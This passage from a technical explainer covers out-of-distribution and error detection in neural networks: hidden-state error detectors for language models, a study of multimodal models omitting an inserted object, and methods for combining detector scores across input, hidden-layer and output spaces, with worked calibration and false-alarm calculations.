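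A detector with a reference set tests whether a prompt resembles the chosen texts. Operators often want to know this. For example, a bank's assistant should probably flag a request for a poem, even though its underlying model was trained on millions of poems. But whether a prompt resembles the reference set is little evidence of whether the model can handle it.

### Do hidden states add to what the answer reveals?

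Many commercial models give outsiders no access to their hidden states, so it matters how much hidden states would add to error detection. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong error detector from the prompt, the answer's text and length, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added hidden states from about 70% of the way through the network.

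When models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, adding hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. This task left little room for improvement, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the detector without hidden states could also read the full response. Both tasks concern errors on familiar kinds of question, so hidden states might help more with OOD prompts.

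Detectors trained on hidden states can also fail under distribution shift. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that such detectors performed close to chance outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks.

### What an answer leaves out

An ordinary answer is weak evidence that the input was ordinary, because a model can leave out things it is able to report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images, making 48 pictures, and showed them to four models that accept images and text. Shin used one prompt to request a careful count of the pairs of ribs and another to request a description of everything visible, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

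In the counting task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 50% and 54% of their answers. With the open prompt, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of their answers. The open prompt hints at an artificial object, so some of these reports could be guesses. With this prompt, GPT-4o reported an added object 36% of the time on pictures that had none. Still, all four models reported objects more often when they were present. Two of the 12 images turned out not to be X-rays and two were duplicates, but removing them did not change the direction of the results.

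The simplest explanation is that the prompt determines what belongs in the answer. "There are 12 pairs of ribs" is a complete reply to the counting question whether or not the picture contains a star. Shin also set the models to choose the most probable token at each step. If a model had a 40% chance of mentioning the star and a 60% chance of stopping, it would always stop. The next-token probabilities could then show clear signs of the star even though the finished answer doesn't mention it.

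An experiment with written descriptions of scans supports this explanation. Each description included a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked one narrow question about the nodule, the models gave answers that averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the second finding. When given an open request, they averaged 1,770 characters and always mentioned it. Length isn't the only factor, because when more questions about the nodule made the answers longer, the two OpenAI models still left the finding out, while Claude Haiku 4.5 included it in 88% of cases. Among newer models told to focus on the nodule, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding, but Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases. Training probably affects how a model balances following the instruction against reporting the danger.

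The study measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's hidden states represented the star during the counting task. The open prompt shows that the model can detect the star when asked to look for anything unusual, but that prompt also produces different activations from the counting prompt. While counting, the model may have represented the star and left it out of its answer, or the information may never have reached the activations that produced the answer. To find out which, researchers could give a model with public weights the counting prompt, with and without the star, and train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

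## Combining evidence from several spaces

No single space reveals every shift, so engineers can run a detector in each one and raise an alarm if any of them does. This either produces more false alarms or requires making each detector less sensitive.

### The cost of an extra detector

Suppose three detectors each flag 5% of ID inputs. If their errors are independent, an ID input passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the system flags 14.3% of ID inputs. The total would be 5% if the detectors always flagged the same inputs, and 15% if no two flagged the same input. To keep the total at 5% with independent detectors, each must have a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95<sup>1/3</sup> = 1.7%.

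At the stricter threshold, each detector misses more OOD inputs. Suppose ID scores have a standard normal distribution and a shift raises one detector's score by 2 standard deviations. That detector catches 64% of the shifted inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 45% at 1.7%. If the other two detectors don't respond to the shift, their chance alarms raise the system's detection rate to 47%.

A single detector with a 5% false alarm rate would catch 64% of inputs under a shift that shows in its own space, and 5% under a shift that shows only in another space. In this example, using three detectors is better unless the engineer is at least 71% sure which space the shift will show in. Someone who worries only about a dirty lens should probably use just an input monitor.

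### Turning scores into p-values

A squared distance may run into the hundreds, while a class probability never exceeds 1, so the raw scores can't be compared directly. A p-value puts them on a common scale. The engineer scores *n* ID inputs held back from training, called the calibration set, and counts how many score at least as high as the new input:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration inputs with score} \ge s(x)\}}{1+n}$$

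In the first example of this kind, detector A gave twenty ordinary photographs the scores 1 to 20. With those as the calibration set, an inked photograph that scores 19.5 has a p-value of 2/21 = 0.095, and one that scores 22 has a p-value of 1/21 = 0.048. Twenty calibration images can't produce a p-value below 1/21, so a detector set to 1.7% false alarms would never raise an alarm unless it had about 60.

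If the engineer flags p-values of 0.05 or less, the false alarm rate is at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. The rate for a particular set can be higher. Its standard deviation around 5% is 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration images and 0.7 points with 999. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier guarantees for covering only the average, since an operator has just one calibration set.

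### Summing, taking the minimum and ordering

The simplest way to combine scores is to add them. This works well if a shift raises all of them and badly if it raises one and lowers another. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal scores. If a shift raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the sum has the same distribution as before, so a test on the sum cannot detect the shift.

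The minimum rule raises an alarm if the smallest of the *K* p-values is at most *α*/*K*, where *α* is the allowed false alarm rate. This is the Bonferroni correction again, applied to detectors instead of coordinates. It keeps the false alarm rate at or below *α* no matter how the scores depend on one another. The table compares the minimum rule with the sum for larger shifts, at a 5% false alarm rate.

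| Change in the two scores, in standard deviations | Caught by the sum | Caught by the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 99.5% | 98% |
| +3 and 0 | 68% | 85% |
| +3 and −3 | 5% | 85% |

The case in the last row is plausible. In the example with 500 coordinates, shift B raised the hidden-layer distance score and made the output look more normal than usual.

Magesh and colleagues use a third rule, which adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from statistics. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if the *i*-th smallest satisfies

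$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha\, i}{K\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K\right)}$$

for at least one *i*. With three detectors and *α* = 5%, the limits are 0.9%, 1.8% and 2.7%. P-values of 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.5% raise an alarm because the third is below 2.7%, although the minimum rule, with its limit of 1.7%, would let the input pass. P-values of 1.2%, 30% and 60% do the opposite. Ordering thus rewards moderate agreement and demands more from a lone detector.

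The sum in the denominator makes the rule valid for any dependence between the scores. Magesh and colleagues also shrink all the limits by a safety margin. They prove that, with a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate stays below *α* with high probability for the particular set in use. No one can guarantee a detection rate without assumptions about the OOD inputs.

They tested the rule on networks trained on CIFAR-10, combining the energy score with Mahalanobis and Gram scores from four or five layers. The Gram score checks whether products of pairs of activations stay within the range seen in training. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across four OOD datasets at a 10% false alarm rate.

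| Method | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Gram, sum over layers | 92–96% | 80–90% |
| Energy | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| Alarm if at least half of all scores agree | 81–91% | 81–84% |
| Ordered p-values of all scores | 97–98% | 95–98% |

Voting did badly because most scores miss any given shift. On the ResNet34, Mahalanobis scores from the second, third and fifth layers often flagged scenes but were of little use for house numbers, which the fourth layer's scores detected better. The minimum rule did nearly as well as ordering, with detection rates 0.7 to 1.1 points lower on the ResNet34 and 1.3 to 3.4 points lower on the DenseNet.

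Adding energy, an output-space score, to the hidden-layer scores changed detection by less than 1 point on the ResNet34 but raised it by more than 3 points on three of the four collections with the DenseNet. Using more scores did not always help. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the combined hidden-layer scores detected 71% of house numbers, while the Gram score alone detected 78%.

### Virtual-logit matching

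ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, joins the hidden layer to the output more tightly. It starts from the residual, the part of the activation vector outside the main directions of the training data. It multiplies the residual's length *r* by a constant *a*, chosen so that the product has the same average size on training images as the highest logit. The result serves as the logit of an extra class, and the OOD score is the softmax probability of that class:

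$$s(x) = \frac{e^{ar}}{e^{ar}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the logits are (4, 2, −1) and the scaled residual is 7, the extra class gets a probability of 0.95, so the input looks out-of-distribution. With the same residual and logits of (10, 8, 5), the probability falls to 0.04 because the evidence for a known class is much stronger. With these higher logits, a scaled residual of 12 would raise the probability to 0.87.

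The log-odds of this probability are *ar* − log Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup>, the scaled residual plus the energy score. Because ViM adds these two terms, very high logits can cancel a large residual, as probably happened under the PGD attack.

### Five kinds of shift in one benchmark

For years, researchers tested most detectors only on unfamiliar classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BROAD benchmark to test them on other shifts. It uses ImageNet as the ID data and adds adversarial examples, computer-generated images, corrupted photographs and photographs that show two known classes. The table gives the AUROC of four single scores and an ensemble on a vision transformer.

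| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

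Averaging the Mahalanobis distance over all layers gave the best result on adversarial and corrupted images and the worst on photographs with two classes, which it rated as more normal than ordinary photographs. The ranking of scores also depended on the network. Mahalanobis distance at the last layer had the best average of any single score on the transformer and the third-worst on a ResNet-50.

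The ensemble fits a mixture of ten normal distributions to the joint density of eight scores, and flags an input as out-of-distribution if its scores have low density. This can reveal an unusual combination of scores even when each score is unremarkable on its own, just as the Mahalanobis distance can for activations.

The ensemble rarely beat the best single score on a given kind of shift, but its worst result was better than the single scores' worst results. The benefit was much smaller on the ResNet-50. The best ensemble averaged 0.739 and the best single score 0.719, a gain of 1.9 points, although the paper's text gives 4.04. Computing all eight scores could take nearly 14 times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. A version with five scores that are quick to compute added only 19–25% to the running time and averaged 0.83 on the transformer.

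### Searching for good combinations

Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, tried combinations of 28 scores on three image collections. One of their four rules is a vote in which ties count as alarms, so with two scores either one can raise the alarm. Another uses the joint distribution of the scores:

$$F(y) = \text{share of calibration images with } s_1 \le y_1,\ \dots,\ s_d \le y_d$$

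It raises an alarm if *F* is above a threshold, which requires all the scores to be fairly high. With two independent scores and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is about 0.70. An image that scores higher than every calibration image on the first score therefore raises an alarm only if it also scores higher than about 70% of them on the second. The third rule fits a smooth formula to the same joint distribution, and the fourth ranks images by how far out their scores lie in the cloud of ID scores.

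| Training images | Near-OOD: best single score | Near-OOD: best combination | Far-OOD: best single score | Far-OOD: best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.866 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.930 | 0.958 |

These AUROCs are the best of twelve combinations of rule and search method, so they somewhat overstate the approach's performance. Some of the other combinations fell up to half a point below the best single score. The researchers also chose which scores to combine using other images from the same OOD collections, which an engineer facing an unknown shift doesn't have. When they used unrelated outside images instead, many of the chosen sets still balanced near-OOD and far-OOD performance in a way no single score matched.

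The choice of scores seems to matter more than the rule for combining them. For pairs of scores, flagging an input when either score is high and flagging it only when both are high gave results that differed by at most 1.7 points, although the search picked the pairs separately for each rule. The best sets often combined scores from different spaces. For far-OOD images on CIFAR-10, the search chose the nearest-neighbour score, the Gram score and ViM. Using more than four scores did not help.

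*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) combines an energy score, ViM, the distance to the nearest class mean and a check on whether features and logits point to the same class. For the first two, it also rescales or clips the activations to widen the gap between ID and OOD inputs. On a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the method had an average FPR95 of 27.6% over four OOD collections, 6 points lower than the best existing method. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, multiplying scores widens the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score. A wider gap is weak evidence of lower error rates, because multiplying a single score by ten also widens it without changing how inputs are ranked.

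### Several encoders and the minimum rule

The features can also come from several networks trained in different ways. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses three encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features), namely CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. For each encoder, diffusion models estimate the density of both the raw and the rescaled ID features, and the method converts each density to a p-value. It then takes the smaller p-value for each encoder, recalibrates it, and takes the smallest over the three encoders.

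The smaller of two p-values needs recalibration because it is not itself a valid p-value. If the two were independent, it would fall below 0.05 for 9.75% of ID images instead of 5%. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, using one of the two versions for each encoder.

| OOD images | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | Minimum over all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.977 | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.951 |
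| Unfamiliar objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.770 | 0.942 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.907 | 0.569 | 0.981 | 0.963 |

The best encoder for each shift beats the combination by about two points, despite a remark in the paper that the combination outperforms every individual encoder. The combination does have a much better worst case, 0.942 compared with 0.841 for CLIP, the next best. Bhuyan proves that, at the same threshold, the minimum catches at least as many OOD inputs as any one encoder. It also raises more false alarms at that threshold, so the proof doesn't contradict the table.

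Leaving out an encoder lowered the AUROC by 11 to 13 points on the shift that encoder detected best and usually raised it slightly on the others. Keeping a detector that misses a shift therefore makes the combination somewhat worse at detecting that shift. The effect was larger with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, where the combination detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.903 for CLIP alone.

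To choose an encoder without using OOD data, Bhuyan suggests blurring ID images, adding noise and measuring how far their log density falls. The average fall was 4,171 for the rescaled ResNet-50 features and 81 for the rescaled DINOv2 features. Ranking all six density models by this fall gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on corrupted images. Six models is a small sample, and because blur and noise are also among the test corruptions, the method may work less well for fog or a scratched lens.

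### Can a combination recover what the features lack?

Li and colleagues doubt that combining features and logits solves anything fundamental. They added a normalised Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability and tested the sum on networks trained on ImageNet. The sum helped some networks detect close-up textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the feature and logit scores it combines. A distinction missing from the last hidden layer is also missing from the logits, so adding the two scores can't restore it.

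This argument doesn't apply to a separate detector on the raw input, because the input still contains what the layers discard. In the example with 500 coordinates, shift A did not change the hidden layer or the output. An input score with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 99% of those inputs. As one of three detectors, each set to a 1.7% false-alarm rate, it would still catch about 97%, so the protection reduces detection only slightly here.

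Another part of the objection does apply to input detectors. They also have to separate differences that matter from those that don't without seeing the OOD data, and Li and colleagues argue that a density model doesn't determine which ones do. Bhuyan lists published results for five detectors that apply diffusion models to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Their AUROCs range from 0.81 to 0.99 on house numbers but from 0.56 to 0.88 on the unfamiliar objects of CIFAR-100, where four of the five score below 0.78. A pixel detector could therefore easily miss a dog that a classifier of cars and trucks mistakes for a truck, even though the dog is clearly different in the pixels.

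The objection therefore applies fully to hybrids of features and logits, but only partly to input detectors. An input detector is worth its share of the false alarms if the engineer can name shifts that it detects but the network's layers discard, such as sensor faults or small marks on the image. For unfamiliar objects, features from a second network trained on more varied images seem a better addition. *READ*, an earlier detector that Novello and colleagues describe, partly follows this approach by adding a score from an autoencoder's latent space to one from the classifier's.

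### Reading the pattern of alarms

With separate detectors, an operator also learns which of them raised the alarm. Each pattern has at least one harmless and one dangerous explanation.

| Alarm | Harmless explanation | Dangerous explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | A change that the network rightly ignores, such as a new viewing angle | An unfamiliar object whose distinguishing features the network discards |
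| Hidden layer only | An unusual example of a known class | A confident error, as with many PGD attacks |
| Output only | An ordinary picture that fits two labels | An unfamiliar object that resembles two known classes |
| None | An ordinary input | An unfamiliar object that every score rates as normal |

An alarm raised only in input space is the hardest to interpret, because the later layers look normal both when the network has correctly ignored a change and when it has missed one that matters. How often each happens depends on the inputs the system receives in use. Suppose that among 10,000 pictures, 200 have a harmless change of lighting and 10 show an object that the network can't tell from a known class. An input detector that flags 90% of the first group, half of the second and 1.7% of the rest raises about 351 alarms, of which 5 are for the dangerous inputs in the second group. Stopping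 the system each time would be hard to justify, but a person could label a sample of the flagged pictures and check whether the network classifies them correctly.

Disagreement between spaces can be informative even if no detector raises an alarm. Rakotoarivony checked whether the class with the highest logit was also the class whose average features were nearest to the input's. On a vision transformer, the two matched for 90% of ImageNet pictures, about 65% of scenes, and 43% of both textures and species photographs. A system that flagged every mismatch would catch 57% of the species photographs and falsely flag 10% of the ImageNet pictures.

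### What should count as out-of-distribution?

When a harmless change in lighting triggers an alarm only in input space, the alarm is correct if the detector is meant to flag any input from a different distribution (the distributional view), but a mistake if it is meant to flag the inputs that this particular network gets wrong (the model-specific view).

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that what counts as OOD should depend on the model. A detector should accept every input the model classifies correctly, shifted or not, and reject every input it misclassifies, including ID inputs. Inputs from unfamiliar classes always count as misclassified. Magesh and colleagues also make the definition depend on the model, but they define OOD through the joint distribution of inputs and the model's outputs.

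Averly and Chao's main evidence comes from two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet in the usual way and one trained with CLIP on captioned images. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, the ordinary network classified 36.2% of the images correctly and the CLIP network 60.6%. With a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of ID images, the ordinary network accepted 71.6% of the renditions and the CLIP network 92.3%.

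By the distributional standard, the CLIP network is much worse at detection. But it is right far more often, and rejecting all the renditions would discard those correct answers. The share of renditions a network accepts, minus the share it answers correctly, gives the minimum share that it accepts but gets wrong. This minimum is 35% for the ordinary network and 32% for the CLIP network, so the two are close by this measure, and both accept too many errors.

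The model-specific view fits what most users want from a classifier, and it explains why a more robust network can look like a worse detector. One drawback is that a network can be right by luck, as some were on skin photographs with rulers, and a detector judged only by whether the network's answers are correct gets credit for accepting those cases. Another is that retraining the network changes which inputs count as OOD, which is awkward when a safety case limits operation to stated conditions. If those conditions exclude fog, the operator needs to know that fog has set in even if the network still classifies correctly.

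The choice of goal affects which spaces to combine. Averly and Chao found that the highest class probability was generally the best of five scores for detecting misclassified inputs from known classes, whether ordinary or shifted, while no score was consistently best on unfamiliar classes. Adding input and hidden-layer detectors therefore serves the distributional goal more than the model-specific one. In BROAD, Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that the scores that were good at detecting adversarial and corrupted images were also good at detecting errors on them, which seems to contradict this. However, their error test compared misclassified shifted images with correctly classified ordinary ones. It left out correctly classified shifted images, which a detector should flag under the distributional goal but not under the model-specific one.

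### Setting thresholds for an unknown threat

Without examples of the threat, engineers can measure false alarms but not misses, so they usually fix the share of ID inputs that the system may flag and accept whatever detection rate results. Tuning the thresholds on stand-in OOD images helps only to the extent that the real threat resembles those images.

Averly and Chao recommend setting the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs instead of 95% of all ID inputs. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 ID pictures correctly. A threshold that accepts 950 of the 1,000 might reject 10 correctly classified pictures and 40 misclassified ones. A threshold set by the new rule would reject 40 correctly classified pictures and might also reject 90 misclassified ones. For a ResNet-50, this change improved the detection of unfamiliar classes with all five scores, most of all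 with the highest class probability. However, the distributional view counts every rejected ID input as a false alarm, so the false alarm rate in this example rises from 5% to 13%.

The false alarm allowance doesn't have to be split equally among the detectors. An engineer who worries more about confident errors than sensor faults could allow 3% for the hidden layer and 1% each for the input and the output. The total false alarm rate is at most 5% however the detectors depend on one another, provided the engineer fixes the split before looking at the results. If the detectors tend to flag the same ID inputs, the combined rate will be below 5%, so it is better to measure it on held-out ID data and loosen the thresholds until it reaches 5%.

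The right total false-alarm rate depends on how harmful a missed OOD input is compared with an unnecessary review. In the earlier example with three detectors and a shift of 2 standard deviations, suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD. With a total rate of 5%, the system catches 47 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms. With 1%, it catches 24 and raises 999. Moving from 1% to 5% therefore adds about 175 reviews for each additional catch. A hospital screening for melanoma might accept that many, but a photo-sorting service would not. The engineer can't calculate this ratio for an unknown shift, but can calculate it for several plausible shifts and choose a total rate that is tolerable for all of them.
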